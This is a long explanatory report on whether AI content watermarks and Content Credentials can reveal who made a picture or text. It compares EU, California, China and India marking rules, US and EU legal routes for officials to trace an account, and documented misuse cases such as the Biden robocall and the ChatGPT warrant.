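| Space needed | 128 bits, which fit in an image watermark | About 2,700 bits, so metadata only |
| If someone breaks the curve | The number still reveals nothing | Old pictures become linkable, and traceable with the register |
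| How tracing ends | The provider deletes its table | Three holders delete their shares, or the developer deletes its register |

Sealing the identity would add almost nothing for the original picture of the minister, because the image service already has the generation record and a state would ask for that. The service could instead encrypt its table to the five bodies and keep the short number in the watermark, but outsiders would then have to trust that it had not kept a readable copy of the table.

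A group signature makes more sense when the program runs on the satirist's own laptop, where there may be no generation record unless the program fetches a number from a server for every picture, as Paint does. With a group signature, the developer learns much less than it would from those requests or from giving each copy a separate certificate, because the satirist contacts the developer only once, to register.

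## Do the laws require identity in the mark?

The European Union, California, China and India all have rules on marking AI output, and none of them requires a mark to contain the user's name. The rules differ on whether each output needs its own number, how much personal data a mark may carry and what records companies must keep.

### The EU asks for a mark without a serial number

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to ensure that synthetic audio, images, video and text are "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". The technique must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible. Nothing in Article 50(2) concerns the person who asked for the content.

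The duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

*Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (June 2026), by Bontcheva, Bechmann and other independent experts whom the EU's AI Office appointed, explains how a provider can comply with the Act. The Code is voluntary and adds no duties to those in the Act, according to the European Commission's web page of the same name. Signatories must take the measures that the Code introduces with "will", but they can ignore those it introduces with "encouraged".

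For files that can hold metadata, signatories will record whether the content is AI-generated or manipulated, sign the record and time-stamp it. The company's name, the AI system's name and the model's version are optional. The Code encourages signatories to add these details "without including privacy-sensitive or business-sensitive information". If personal data is strictly necessary, or the user asks to include it, the provider must follow data protection law and is encouraged to keep the data in a separate part of the metadata. A program could then later redact a name from a C2PA record without changing the AI label.

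The Code does not call for a unique identifier. The minister's picture could comply with a short record containing the AI label, the company's signature and the time. Of these, the time could help most in finding the satirist, for the reasons given earlier.

Pictures that start from a photograph get less protection. Signatories will keep existing "metadata markings" on content that users put into their systems, and their terms of use must forbid users to remove such markings on purpose. The Code allows exceptions for legitimate processing, such as security audits and research, but does not mention privacy. If a camera's credential counts as a marking, the image service should keep the record of where the satirist took the rally photograph, and a satirist who removed it afterwards would break the service's terms. Suppliers of open-source models only have to tell users that keeping the markings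 is good practice.

### The 200-token rule

Images, audio and video need both a watermark and metadata. Plain text cannot carry metadata, so the Code requires only a watermark, and only for texts longer than 200 tokens (roughly 150 English words). The mock press release therefore needs a watermark, but a caption does not. Anthropic introduced Claude's text watermark to comply with the Act.

Bontcheva and colleagues acknowledge that a mark in a text this short may be less reliable. If the subject leaves a model so little freedom that only 60% of 200 tokens are green on the red-green test, about one unmarked text in 350 would have at least as many green tokens. An exam board that accepted 60% as sufficient evidence would wrongly flag about 28 of 10,000 human-written essays of that length. The Code therefore lets providers restrict their text detectors to verified experts until better detectors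 exist. Those experts include educational organisations, so the exam board might still get access.

The Code's wording on privacy-sensitive information covers metadata. It does not specify what a watermark's payload may hold, so it neither requires nor forbids an account number there. EU data protection law would still apply, because a number that a company can match to a customer is personal data in that company's hands. Another measure would make an account number harder to keep secret, because signatories will include any additional information from a watermark in the detection results, although the Code encourages them to show the public less detail than experts. A provider can avoid the problem by using a one-bit watermark.

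### What European providers may log

A provider may also keep fingerprints or logs of its output to recognise content that has lost its mark. The Code makes this optional and limits it to "the output data". Users must be able to see the logging policy and control what the provider logs and for how long. The provider must delete the logs once they have served their purpose, and must respect the protection of journalists' sources. The measure creates no general commitment to log, monitor or keep prompts.

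A database that stores an account number with each fingerprint, so that the image service could trace the minister's picture, seems to go beyond output data. But the limit applies to logs that a provider keeps for recognising its output. It does not require the provider to delete the satirist's chat history or the provider's own abuse records, which can also be used to trace the picture.

The rules on detectors cover the journalist who wants to check a leaked memo. Signatories will treat anything submitted as privacy-sensitive, use it almost only for detection and delete it immediately afterwards. For security, they may keep minimal data such as traffic logs for a limited time. The journalist can download a signed result with a hash of the memo and a time-stamp, which can prove the outcome after the company has deleted its copy. The Code also suggests that companies ask only for a derivative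 of the memo that does not reveal its meaning, so they would not receive the memo itself.

Police, the media, researchers and civil society groups get free access to detectors with no limit on the number of checks. Police could test everything a named person has published, but they would need other legal powers to get the provider's account records.

By 2 February 2027, signatories must also make their detectors work together. One option is a shared access method that routes a query to the right detectors. Another is a "signpost", a publicly readable sign in the content that shows which provider's detector to use. Everyone can see that provider's name, but a checker then has to send the document to only one company instead of possibly several. Signatories that choose the shared access method must avoid unnecessary traffic to other services when a signpost is available.

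### California requires a number

California's act covers images, video and audio but not text. In its original form, reproduced in AGORA's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), part of a database of AI laws, it requires a "latent disclosure", a hidden mark that conveys four things:

- the provider's name
- the name and version of the AI system
- the time and date of creation or alteration
- a unique identifier

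The mark can hold these itself or link to a permanent website that does.

The act does not define the identifier. A fresh random number for each picture, like the one in Microsoft Paint's images, should be enough, but the wording does not rule out a number derived from an account. The European rules differ here because they do not require a number in the record, although the chairs of the group that wrote the marking part of the EU Code call their rules "aligned" with California's in a statement from the Office of Senator Josh Becker, *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026).

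The 2024 act divided provenance data into two kinds. "System provenance data" describes the type of device or service, or the content's authenticity, and cannot reasonably be linked to a particular user. "Personal provenance data" contains either personal information or unique information about a device, system or service that can reasonably be linked to a particular user. Each provider had to offer a free detection tool that showed the system data and withheld the personal data. The provider could not keep any personal provenance data from files that people submitted to the tool.

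This division controlled only what the provider's tool displayed. The mark itself could still contain personal data, which anyone could see with another program that could read the file. The law required the provider to put a unique identifier in the mark. If the provider's records connected that identifier to an account, it was arguably personal data, which the law forbade the provider's tool to show.

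AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* (2025) amended the law so that personal provenance data no longer included information within a digital signature. California defines a digital signature as a method that "identifies the user or entity" vouching for the signed information. So if the satirist signed the picture with a certificate in their own name, the provider's tool was allowed to show the name. The EU Code's glossary instead defines a signature as a way to verify the provider.

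### What SB 1000 changed

SB 1000 became law on 30 September 2026 and took effect immediately. The final text, on CalMatters' legislative tracker (2026), drops the term "personal provenance data" along with its exception for signatures. The tool must now withhold all "personal information" found in a file unless the person concerned has expressly agreed to include it. Before agreeing, the person must be warned that nobody can retract the information from copies already in circulation.

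"Personal information" has the same meaning as in California's consumer privacy law. That definition is broad and includes identifiers that could reasonably be linked to someone, so it may still cover an identifier that leads to an account. But the privacy law protects California residents, whereas the 2024 wording referred to any user, so users who live elsewhere may have lost some protection.

SB 1000 keeps the unique identifier. The mark must now also show whether the system created the content or altered it, and providers no longer have to offer users a visible label.

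The other important change is that SB 1000 applies to any system open to the public in California, while the 2024 act applied only to systems with more than a million monthly visitors or users. This closes a gap in detection, but it makes the required fields more revealing. If a service has 200 customers who each make one picture a day, a mark with the service's name and a creation time rounded to the hour narrows the source to about eight customers. The law doesn't require a particular precision for the time, so a small provider could perhaps round it further.

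One clause could help people who want to stay anonymous, because it bars a provider from making access to its AI system depend on personal information "beyond what is strictly necessary to comply with this chapter". Read literally, this would stop a service from requiring a phone number at registration, since nothing in the chapter calls for one. It is unclear whether courts will read the clause that literally, because paid services need payment details and many collect phone numbers to limit abuse. If they do, a service that sold blind-signed tokens would comply more easily than one that required an account.

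Senator Becker, who wrote both the 2024 act and SB 1000, has promised more than either requires. His office told consumers they would be able to learn where content came from and, "in many cases, who created it", but the required fields identify only the company and its system. A person's name would have to come from information that person chose to add.

### California's platforms in 2027 and cameras in 2028

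From 1 January 2027, AB 853 requires platforms with more than two million monthly users to look for provenance data in widely adopted formats and let users inspect the system data. Where technically feasible, they may not knowingly strip that data or a digital signature. Until then, the satirist could hope that a social network would discard the picture's credential, but on platforms that obey the law, the AI label and the company's name should survive.

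The law does not stop a platform from removing personal information, but the rule on signatures would require it to keep a certificate in the satirist's own name, because the certificate is part of a digital signature. An anonymous signature such as BBS might not get this protection, because it identifies neither a user nor a company.

From the same date, sites that offer AI models for download must not knowingly supply a system that leaves out the required disclosures. If the satirist ran a downloaded model on a laptop, the program could choose a random identifier for each picture without contacting a server. The picture would carry the identifier that California requires, and no company would have a record of it.

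California's rules for cameras are lighter. Cameras and phones that manufacturers first produce for sale in the state on or after 1 January 2028 must offer a hidden disclosure and embed it by default. The disclosure gives the manufacturer's name, the device's name and version number, and the time and date. The law doesn't require a serial number, owner or location, so a C2PA record with GPS coordinates would contain more than it requires.

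### China puts the company in the file and the user in the records

In 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China and three other agencies issued the *Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content*, which took effect on 1 September that year. The Measures require a visible label on content that could mislead the public and a hidden label in the file's metadata. The hidden label must record that the content is synthetic, along with the provider's name or code and a reference number for the content. The agencies encourage watermarks but do not require them.

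The mandatory standard GB 45438-2025 sets the format. In this example the values are fictional:

```
"AIGC": {
  "Label":              "1",
  "ContentProducer":    "Example Image Services",
  "ProduceID":          "7f3a90c2",
  "ReservedCode1":      "",
  "ContentPropagator":  "Example Social",
  "PropagateID":        "5518204",
  "ReservedCode2":      ""
}
```

A label of 1 means the content is AI-generated, 2 means it may be, and 3 means the platform suspects it is. The provider fills in the next two fields, and no field is meant for the user. The reserved fields can hold data that protects the label against tampering, but the basic label doesn't require a signature, so anyone with a metadata editor could change it.

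Platforms have to read the label and show a notice beside the post. If they find no hidden label, they rely on the user's declaration or on signs that the content is synthetic, and word the notice more cautiously. In each case the platform adds its name or code and a number of its own to the metadata. The minister's picture would then contain two numbers, one that the image service could look up and one that the social network could. If the second matched the address of a public post, a stranger with a copy of the file might find the pseudonym under which it first appeared.

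The provider's records contain the link to a person. A user may ask for output without the visible label, for instance to use it in a film. The provider may agree once its user agreement makes clear that the user is responsible for labelling, but it must then keep logs, including information about the recipient, for at least six months. The provider must still include the hidden label.

China's rules on "deep synthesis" services, in force since January 2023, go further by requiring providers to verify users' real identities, for example through a mobile number or an identity card number. Providers may not offer publishing services to people they have not verified. Although the satirist's name is not in the picture, the provider can therefore trace the content number to an account and then to a verified person, for as long as it keeps the records.

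### India's identifier and the victim's right to a name

India's amended IT Rules took effect on 20 February 2026. They cover audio, images and video that realistically depict a person or event, according to *IT Act & Rules*, a set of questions and answers from the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY). A photorealistic image of a minister asleep would fall under the rules, but a cartoon of the same scene probably would not. AI-written text is outside the rules' definition.

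Content that the rules permit needs a visible or audible label and, where technically feasible, permanent metadata or a similar mechanism. According to the law firm JSA (2026), this must include a unique identifier for "the computer resource used to create or modify such information". Services may not let users remove this identifier, and the ministry gives an option to export a file without its metadata as an example of a violation.

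How much the identifier reveals depends on what counts as the computer resource. India's main technology statute uses the term for computers, networks and software. An online image service could therefore use one identifier for its own system, which all its customers would share. If the satirist generates the picture on a laptop, the resource might be the laptop, and its identifier would link all the pictures made on it, just as a certificate for each installed copy of a program would. It is also uncertain whether the rules cover the supplier of such a program, because they bind intermediaries, the legal term for online services and platforms.

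A minister told parliament in August that the labels and "traceable metadata" let users recognise synthetic material, according to IANS's *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI‑generated deepfakes; mandates faster takedown* (2026). Recognising synthetic material does not require an identifier for each user.

Other provisions concern identity directly. *Regulating Artificially Generated Media*, a commentary on the amendments, quotes the possible consequences for someone who makes prohibited content. A platform may remove the content and suspend the account "without vitiating the evidence". It may also, "in accordance with applicable law", identify the user and disclose the identity to a complainant who is a victim or acts for one.

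The minister might well qualify as a victim. In JSA's summary, prohibited content includes a false portrayal of a real person "in a manner likely to deceive". If the picture had lost its label and readers had taken it for a photograph, the minister could ask for the satirist's name on that ground. The phrase about applicable law suggests that the platform would need a separate legal basis, such as a court order, to disclose it. Outlook India's *AI, Anonymity and Accountability* likewise describes disclosure as subject to legal safeguards and due process. The quoted clause does not specify who decides whether a complainant is a victim, and a platform worried about its own liability might disclose the name without waiting for a judge.

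The satirist's name would come from their account. India's IT Rules of 2021 require services to keep registration information for 180 days after a user closes an account. Large social networks must now ask users, before publication, whether a post contains synthetic content, and check the answer. A false answer would give the platform evidence against the satirist even without a mark.

### The four regimes compared

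| | What the mark must contain | Limits on personal data in the mark | Records that can lead to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union (AI Act and Code) | Machine-readable sign of AI origin; under the Code, signed and time-stamped metadata plus a watermark, or a watermark alone for plain text | Code encourages providers to leave it out of metadata; data protection law applies | None required; optional logs cover outputs only |
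| California | Provider, system and version, time, unique identifier, whether created or altered | None on the file; the provider's tool shows it only with consent | None required |
| China | Sign of AI origin, provider's name or code, content number; platforms add their own name or code and number | No field for the user | Verified identity; logs of who received output without a visible label, for at least six months |
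| India | Where feasible, permanent metadata with an identifier for the computer resource | None in the marking rule | Registration data, for 180 days after an account closes |

An online service with many customers can use a mark that does not identify the satirist to a stranger and still comply with the law in all four places. In the EU it can also leave out any number that its own records could link to the account. California and China require it to include a number, but only China also requires it to know who the user is.

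A lawful mark is most likely to point to one person when the provider is small or the user's own machine generates the content. California's fields could nearly identify a customer of a service with 200 users. India's identifier could nearly identify a laptop's owner if regulators decide that the laptop is the computer resource.

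## How could provenance marks help a state find an author?

None of the labelling laws requires a satirical image to carry its author's name, so officials who want the name have to get it from a company. They would read a number from the file, then ask the image service which account it belongs to and who holds that account.

Officials in the United States or the European Union need no legal authority to read the number if the picture is public. Anyone can read a number in a Content Credential with free software. If the number is in a watermark's payload, officials may have to send the picture to the provider and ask it to decode the mark. A one-bit watermark contains no number that they could look up.

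### What American officials need

The main American law is the Stored Communications Act of 1986. It covers companies that let people communicate and companies that offer the public computer storage or processing. The U.S. Department of Justice, in an archived manual, instructs prosecutors to first decide which of these, if either, a company is. An image service that processes prompts on its own computers probably falls under the Act. If it doesn't, the Act doesn't protect the service's customers, and an ordinary subpoena might be enough to get their records.

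The Act requires only a subpoena for basic subscriber details. The subpoena may come from a grand jury, a trial or an agency that a statute authorises to issue its own. The official text on GovInfo lists the records the company must then hand over, such as the customer's name, address, session times, temporary network addresses and means of payment, including card or bank account numbers. Such an agency can issue its subpoena without a judge's approval or evidence that the customer committed a crime. If the recipient resists, courts generally ask whether the inquiry is within the agency's powers, whether the demand is specific enough and whether the records are reasonably relevant.

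The government needs a court order to get other customer records. According to *Privacy*, part of a legal guide by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the government must offer "specific and articulable facts" showing reasonable grounds to believe that the records are relevant and material to a criminal investigation. It normally needs a search warrant for prompts and stored pictures.

The kind of number in the mark could therefore determine whether officials need a judge's approval. An account number fits the Act's phrase "other subscriber number or identity", so officials can easily subpoena the name behind it. A generation number is harder to classify because the statute doesn't mention it. Officials could compare it to a temporary network address, which internet providers routinely match to a customer in response to a subpoena. The image service could reply that a generation number points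 to a record of what a customer made, which is more revealing than a record of a connection, and insist on a court order. Whether officials need one may depend on how hard the company is willing to argue.

The satirist may never hear of the demand, because the government doesn't have to notify anyone when it asks for these records. The company may tell its customer unless a court forbids it, but if it complies without doing so, the satirist won't know to object.

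American agents have already asked an AI company to trace content back to an account. In October 2025, Forbes reported on a warrant ordering OpenAI to identify a ChatGPT user from prompts the user had described to an undercover agent in an investigation of child abuse sites. The demand relied on OpenAI's logs and needed no watermark.

### What European officials need

The EU's e-Evidence Regulation has applied since 18 August 2026. It lets authorities in one member state send a "production order" directly to a provider's representative in another, even if the provider is an American company. Providers normally have ten days to answer, or eight hours in an emergency. The regulation covers only criminal proceedings, so officials can't use it to identify someone who embarrassed them unless there is an alleged offence.

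| What officials want | United States | EU, under the e-Evidence Regulation |
|---|---|---|
| The number in a public file | No authority needed | No authority needed |
| The account behind a generation number | Subpoena or court order, depending on how courts classify the record | Prosecutor or judge if the request serves only to identify the user; otherwise a judge |
| The account holder's name and payment details | Subpoena | Prosecutor or judge, for any criminal offence |
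| The prompt and other pictures | Search warrant | Judge, generally for offences with a maximum sentence of at least three years |

The regulation may not cover an image service. It covers services that store or process data for users only if storage is a defining component of the service. A service that keeps each customer's pictures in a gallery probably qualifies, but one that deletes each picture after delivering it may not. National law would still apply to a provider in the investigators' own country.

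The provider's home state isn't notified of an order for subscriber details, so it has no formal chance to refuse. Protection then depends largely on what the requesting country treats as a crime. From 2021 Germany's criminal code allowed up to three years' imprisonment for insulting a politician in a way likely to considerably hinder their public work. In November 2024 police searched the home of a Bavarian man who had shared a mock shampoo advertisement calling Robert Habeck, then the economy minister, an idiot. A picture of a minister asleep on unpaid bills is fairly similar, and a three-year maximum would allow a judge to order the provider to disclose the prompt as well.

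### Subpoenas for the names of critics

In September 2025 the US Department of Homeland Security sent Meta an administrative subpoena to find out who ran MontCo Community Watch, a set of Facebook and Instagram accounts that posted about immigration agents in a Pennsylvania county. The department relied on a customs statute that lets officials demand records about imported goods. The American Civil Liberties Union asked a court to block the subpoena, and the department withdrew it in January 2026, before a judge ruled on whether the statute allows such a demand.

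The New York Times reported in February 2026 that the department had sent hundreds of such subpoenas to Google, Meta, Reddit and Discord over several months, and that some of the companies had complied with at least some of them. The government said the subpoenas were for its agents' safety, and a post that gives an agent's location does raise a different issue from a joke about a minister. But a subpoena for a name looks the same in both cases. Because of the withdrawals, only people who find a lawyer in time learn how weak the legal basis was.

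None of these demands needed a provenance mark, because each post already showed an account name and officials could ask the platform about it. A mark gives them a second company to ask. If the satirist opened the pseudonymous social media account without a phone number and always used Tor, a subpoena to the social network would produce very little. But if the satirist paid for the image service by card, officials could trace the number in the picture to that card through the image service. They could do the same with a copy that somebody printed on a placard or forwarded in a group chat without the account name, as long as the mark survives.

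### The yellow dots on printed pages

Many colour laser printers have used a similar scheme for decades, adding a pattern of yellow dots, too faint to notice in ordinary light, to every page. In 2005 the Electronic Frontier Foundation decoded the pattern from Xerox's DocuColor printers. A grid of 15 columns and 8 rows, repeated across the sheet, encodes the date and time of printing and the printer's serial number, with extra dots for checking errors. Xerox had developed its code in the 1980s to ease governments' fears of counterfeit banknotes. Buyers learned of it mostly from journalists and researchers some twenty years later.

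Printer tracking dots identify a printer, so investigators need a sales record, a warranty registration or an employer's print log to link it to a person. In 2004, Dutch authorities used such a code to track counterfeiters who had used a Canon printer. There is little public evidence of the dots being used this way outside counterfeiting cases.

The most famous case, Reality Winner's arrest in 2017, is a weaker example than people often assume. That June, The Intercept published a scan of a secret report by the US National Security Agency. The security researcher Robert Graham decoded the printer's tracking dots in the scan and found a serial number and a printing time of 6:20 on 9 May. But the FBI had already arrested Winner, and its affidavit relied on other evidence. Creases showed that someone had printed the document, the agency's logs showed that six people had done so, and only Winner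 among them had emailed the news outlet from a work computer. The affidavit didn't mention the dots, which could have confirmed the identification but weren't needed to make it.

In 2018 Richter, Escher and colleagues at the Technical University of Dresden wrote that nearly all modern colour laser printers print tracking dots. They also released software that masks the pattern by adding more dots. A code designed to trace counterfeit banknotes was therefore also printed on school newsletters and protest leaflets. No statute required it, and little prevented officials from using it for other purposes. An image service that puts an account number in a payload that outsiders cannot read would create the same problem, and it would also hold a customer list that could match the number to a person.

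### Seven invented cases

WITNESS, a human rights group that helps people document abuses on video, published *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk* (Castellanos et al.) in July 2026. The report uses seven adversarial scenarios to examine how states and others could misuse Content Credentials. Each is a story about how a person with a plausible job could come to harm through the standard. The scenarios illustrate three routes to harm: governments misusing laws and regulations, powerful bodies capturing the system's architecture, and companies implementing it badly. Around thirty experts reviewed the work, according to WITNESS's *Reclaiming Trust Together* (2026).

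Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (2026) gives the example of a documentary filmmaker whose distributors require editing software that supports C2PA. When she installs it, she enters her name, email address and country. By default, the program attaches these details to every file she exports, through the identity extension described earlier. The setting that turns this off is in an advanced panel she has never opened. Months later, she films managers confronting workers who are trying to organise, and sends the clip to a press freedom group abroad. She intends to stay anonymous, but the file contains her name.

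Nobody in this story needs a subpoena, and the filmmaker hasn't used AI. The story depends on a product that turns the optional extension on by default and explains it badly. A software company could fix that default in an afternoon.

The other scenario is harder to fix. A human rights organisation documents war crimes and removes its staff's names from the footage. In safer countries it publishes videos signed under its own name, which show the tool it uses. The war footage carries the same tool signature. Services that index Content Credentials make these signatures searchable, so a state can match the two sets of files even though no field in the footage contains personal information. It can then combine the match with what it knows about who works in the area. If twelve people in the conflict zone were using that tool and nine of them worked for the organisation, the signature alone would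 give a 75% probability that the footage came from the organisation.

WITNESS built these hypothetical cases to expose weaknesses, so they can't show how often such harm occurs. There appears to be no publicly documented case in which a state has identified someone through an AI watermark or a Content Credential. It could still have happened, since demands for customer records are often secret and investigators can use a lead without mentioning it in court. The marks are also new, and officials have easier ways to identify someone when a provider has logs or a platform has an account name.

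Experiments support parts of these scenarios. *Privacy and security challenges of content provenance and authenticity systems* (McCollum, 2026) compares Castellanos's research with a security analysis from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County. The Maryland researchers found that photographs with one-use certificates could still share enough details, such as editing tool versions and sequences of edits, to be linked to one device. They also found that checking software running on a user's own machine contacted a server once a minute during a session, which shows when an investigator is examining a file and for how long.

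WITNESS worries about profiles that grow over years, but the Maryland team found that signed files can stop validating within a year. McCollum thinks this limits how far back a reliable profile could reach. That limit seems weak, because an expired certificate doesn't erase the times, tools and places in a file, and a state that collects files as people publish them can check each signature while it is still valid.

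WITNESS wants red lines and oversight in place before the system spreads. It gave its most specific advice earlier, in *Privacy-First Transparency* (2026), a response to a draft of the EU's Code. It asked for marks to contain no personally identifiable information by default, for providers to minimise and protect any user data that is strictly necessary, and for control over that data not to be centralised. These rules would have protected the filmmaker but not the human rights organisation, because a tool signature isn't personal information. They would protect the satirist only if a random generation number counted as user data.

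### Why anonymous speech matters

In 1988 Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets opposing a proposed school tax in Westerville, Ohio. Some were signed only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers". Ohio required campaign literature to carry its author's name and address, and the state's elections commission fined her $100. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995) the US Supreme Court struck the law down by seven votes to two. The majority saw anonymity as a way to protect unpopular speakers from retaliation, and held that Ohio could punish fraud directly without making every leafleteer sign. In dissent, Justice Antonin Scalia argued that anonymity "facilitates wrong by eliminating accountability".

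The judgment bears most directly on laws that would require the mark to include a name. It doesn't stop a prosecutor from tracing one author for a good reason. A person who learns of a subpoena can invoke the same First Amendment right to challenge it, as the owners of MontCo Community Watch did, but that right is of little use to someone who is never notified.

David Kaye, then the UN Special Rapporteur on freedom of expression, took the argument further in a 2015 report to the Human Rights Council. He concluded that anonymity and encryption give people the privacy they need to form and share opinions, and that any restriction on them must have a basis in law, serve a legitimate aim and be necessary and proportionate. He advised states not to make identification a condition of using online services. China requires providers to verify the identity of people who use generative services, which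 is the kind of rule Kaye opposed. This requirement makes the satirist far easier to trace than any field in a file does.

In *Do We Need a Right to Reality?*, Castellanos and Santos (2026) apply the principle to provenance, arguing for protecting information about how content was made without revealing who made it. Defenders of marking mostly agree with that aim but dispute whether marks threaten it.

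### "The marks don't contain names"

The main provenance systems do not need to identify the author. Anthropic says its watermark contains nothing about users. C2PA's *Due Diligence Actions* states that the standard's own fields have not allowed explicit personal information since version 2.0, and that no C2PA workflow requires sensitive information.

A file can lead to a name without containing one, as Paint's number might. The C2PA standard also doesn't stop others from adding names. C2PA's own document notes that some governments already make journalists on social media register their identity, and use such laws to suppress dissent. WITNESS's report warns that a government could require registered journalists to attach verified identities to their work without any change to the specification.

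*Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (2026) proposes embedding information that identifies the user in the generated content itself, with controlled tracing if someone misuses it, because provider records fail when people run open-source tools on their own computers. Those people would also lose the most anonymity from such a mark, since no company could otherwise connect a picture to the satirist who made it.

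### "The provider knows anyway"

This is the better argument. If the image service keeps logs, it can trace the minister's picture with or without a mark, and the Forbes case shows that investigators know to ask for the logs. A mark that identifies only the service adds little to what the logs provide.

A generation number in the mark makes it easier for officials to find out who generated a picture. Without one, they have to guess which company's system made the picture and ask that company to compare it with everything it has stored. The company may have no fingerprints to search, may find several near matches, and can object that the demand covers millions of customers. With a number, officials can ask about a single customer in one line, and the search takes so little work that they can repeat it for every picture they dislike.

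An account number in the mark would still lead to the customer after the provider had deleted its generation records.

### "Use a tool that doesn't mark"

The satirist could run an open-weight model at home or strip the credential before posting. Both methods work today for people who know the mark is there, which the filmmaker didn't, but they can attract attention. Techdirt points out that if few people use anonymity software for ordinary purposes, using it can be revealing. Similarly, if everyone else's pictures have credentials, a file without one stands out.

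Platforms could penalize people who opt out by showing unmarked content to fewer people. Goldman (2025), in *Big Tech's C2PA content credentials standard for fighting deepfakes*, reported that content from people who opt out could end up marked as less trustworthy, and that TikTok opts its users in automatically. Paquin likewise expects that platforms may prioritize content whose origin they can verify. C2PA's *Initial Adoption Assessment* lists a related possible harm, that markets for journalism will pay less to people who can't use the tools consistently "because of privacy or other reasons".

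For now the risk is mostly a forecast. Castellanos and Santos note that most content still carries no provenance information, so a platform that demoted everything unmarked would bury nearly all of its users' posts. Platforms have less reason to hold back as phones and editing programs add credentials by default. WITNESS asked in 2022 what would happen to people who can't or prefer not to use such tools once credentials become a required source of trust. An established newspaper could vouch for an unmarked photograph with its reputation, but someone posting from a conflict zone under a pseudonym has no such reputation and would have to choose between being traceable and being ignored.

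## How much does attribution help investigators?

In the best-documented cases of AI misuse, nobody appears to have found the culprit by reading a mark in the content. Investigators relied mostly on telephone records, undercover chats and a seized website, and partly on AI companies' own records. The cases are few, and officials, companies or reporters chose to publicise them. Some predate widespread marking, so they are better evidence of what investigators can do without account marks than of what such marks would add.

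### The Biden robocall

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received calls in which a clone of President Biden's voice encouraged them not to vote. The caller ID showed the number of a former chair of the state's Democratic Party, who had no part in the calls.

The *Forfeiture Order* (2024) from the FCC, the US telecommunications regulator, describes how investigators traced the calls back one company at a time. Lingo Telecom, which had put many of the calls on the network, identified its customer as Life Corporation. Life Corporation identified Voice Broadcasting, an affiliated firm, whose client was the political consultant Steve Kramer. Emails that Kramer supplied under subpoena show that a script went out at 8:57 on the morning before the calls and two versions of the recording came back by 10:13. Kramer's father paid $150 for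 the recordings.

The recording provided a second lead. Pindrop, a company that detects voice fraud, analysed the audio and found a 99% likelihood that ElevenLabs' software had made it, according to PolitiFact. On 27 January, a week after the recording was made, Fortune (2024) reported, citing a person familiar with the matter, that ElevenLabs had traced the clip to its creator and suspended the account. On 6 February, the New Hampshire Attorney General's *Voter Suppression AI Robocall Investigation Update* (2024) named Life Corporation as the source of the calls, but the office could not yet confirm that ElevenLabs was involved.

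The AI company was therefore probably the first to know whose account it was, and it needed only the provider's name to start looking. Pindrop's analysis supplied that name, as a watermark without a number could have done. But the account led to someone Kramer had hired rather than to Kramer himself. JURIST's *New Hampshire AI robocall imitating President Joe Biden* reports that the Associated Press and NBC News identified its user as Paul Carpenter, a Louisiana magician. Carpenter told the Associated Press that he had thought Kramer was working for the Biden campaign.

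The FCC fined Kramer $6 million. He admitted creating the calls, but a jury acquitted him of every criminal charge, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025).

### A suspect who quoted ChatGPT

The ChatGPT warrant mentioned earlier came from an investigation that began in 2019. According to heise online's *Precedent*, the US Department of Homeland Security was looking for the suspected operator or moderator of at least 15 dark-web forums, with at least 300,000 users, where people shared child abuse images among other things. The forums ran on Tor, which hides network addresses. The suspect mentioned ChatGPT to an undercover agent and shared some harmless exchanges with it, including a question about Sherlock Holmes meeting a character from Star Trek and a comic poem in the style of Donald Trump.

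The agents already knew the text came from OpenAI and had long passages of it word for word, so OpenAI only had to search its stored chats, and it answered the warrant with a spreadsheet. Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, considers a false match highly unlikely because the warrant covered only the account that had entered a particular prompt and received two particular long answers.

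The agents identified the suspect from personal details in the same chats, not from the spreadsheet. The suspect had mentioned undergoing medical examinations, living in Germany for seven years and having a father who served in Afghanistan, which led them to a 36-year-old who had worked at Ramstein Air Base and applied for a job at the Pentagon.

### Stolen keys

Microsoft's case against the group it calls Storm-2139 shows how an account mark could point to the victims of a theft. Microsoft's proposed *Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that the group stole API keys, the codes that software uses to identify itself as a paying customer, from companies that used Microsoft's AI service. It alleges that the group then sold access to other people, some of whom generated sexual images of celebrities. The owners of the keys included firms in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. An account number on each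 image would have led investigators to the owners of the stolen keys.

The images carried Content Credentials when they left Microsoft's system. The credentials identified the service but not the customer, and the group's software could remove them and insert its own metadata.

Microsoft sued ten unnamed defendants in December 2024, and the court let it seize a website the group depended on. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) reports that members then speculated about one another's identities on channels Microsoft was monitoring, and several people emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame somebody else. By the end of February Microsoft had named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and was preparing criminal referrals. The complaint attributes the names to "investigation and discovery", so the extent of the informers' contribution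 is uncertain.

All four had allegedly built or supplied the tools. The complaint also lists four people who allegedly used the tools to make the celebrity images. Microsoft knew these users only by their online aliases.

### Chats that gave away an operation

Provider records mattered most in the two influence operations that OpenAI made public on 8 October 2026 in *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*. A Russian group had used ChatGPT mainly to write progress reports to an unknown superior. These reports discussed pay scales, hiring and firing at the Social Research Center, a supposed think tank in Latin America (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media*). OpenAI concluded that the group was probably running the centre. The centre's local employees seem not to have known.

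A watermark detector would have missed most of this. According to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, much of what the centre published was original research by those employees. The group did use ChatGPT for fake leaked documents and audio scripts. A watermark in a forged document would have helped fact-checkers, but it couldn't have shown who was paying the think tank's staff.

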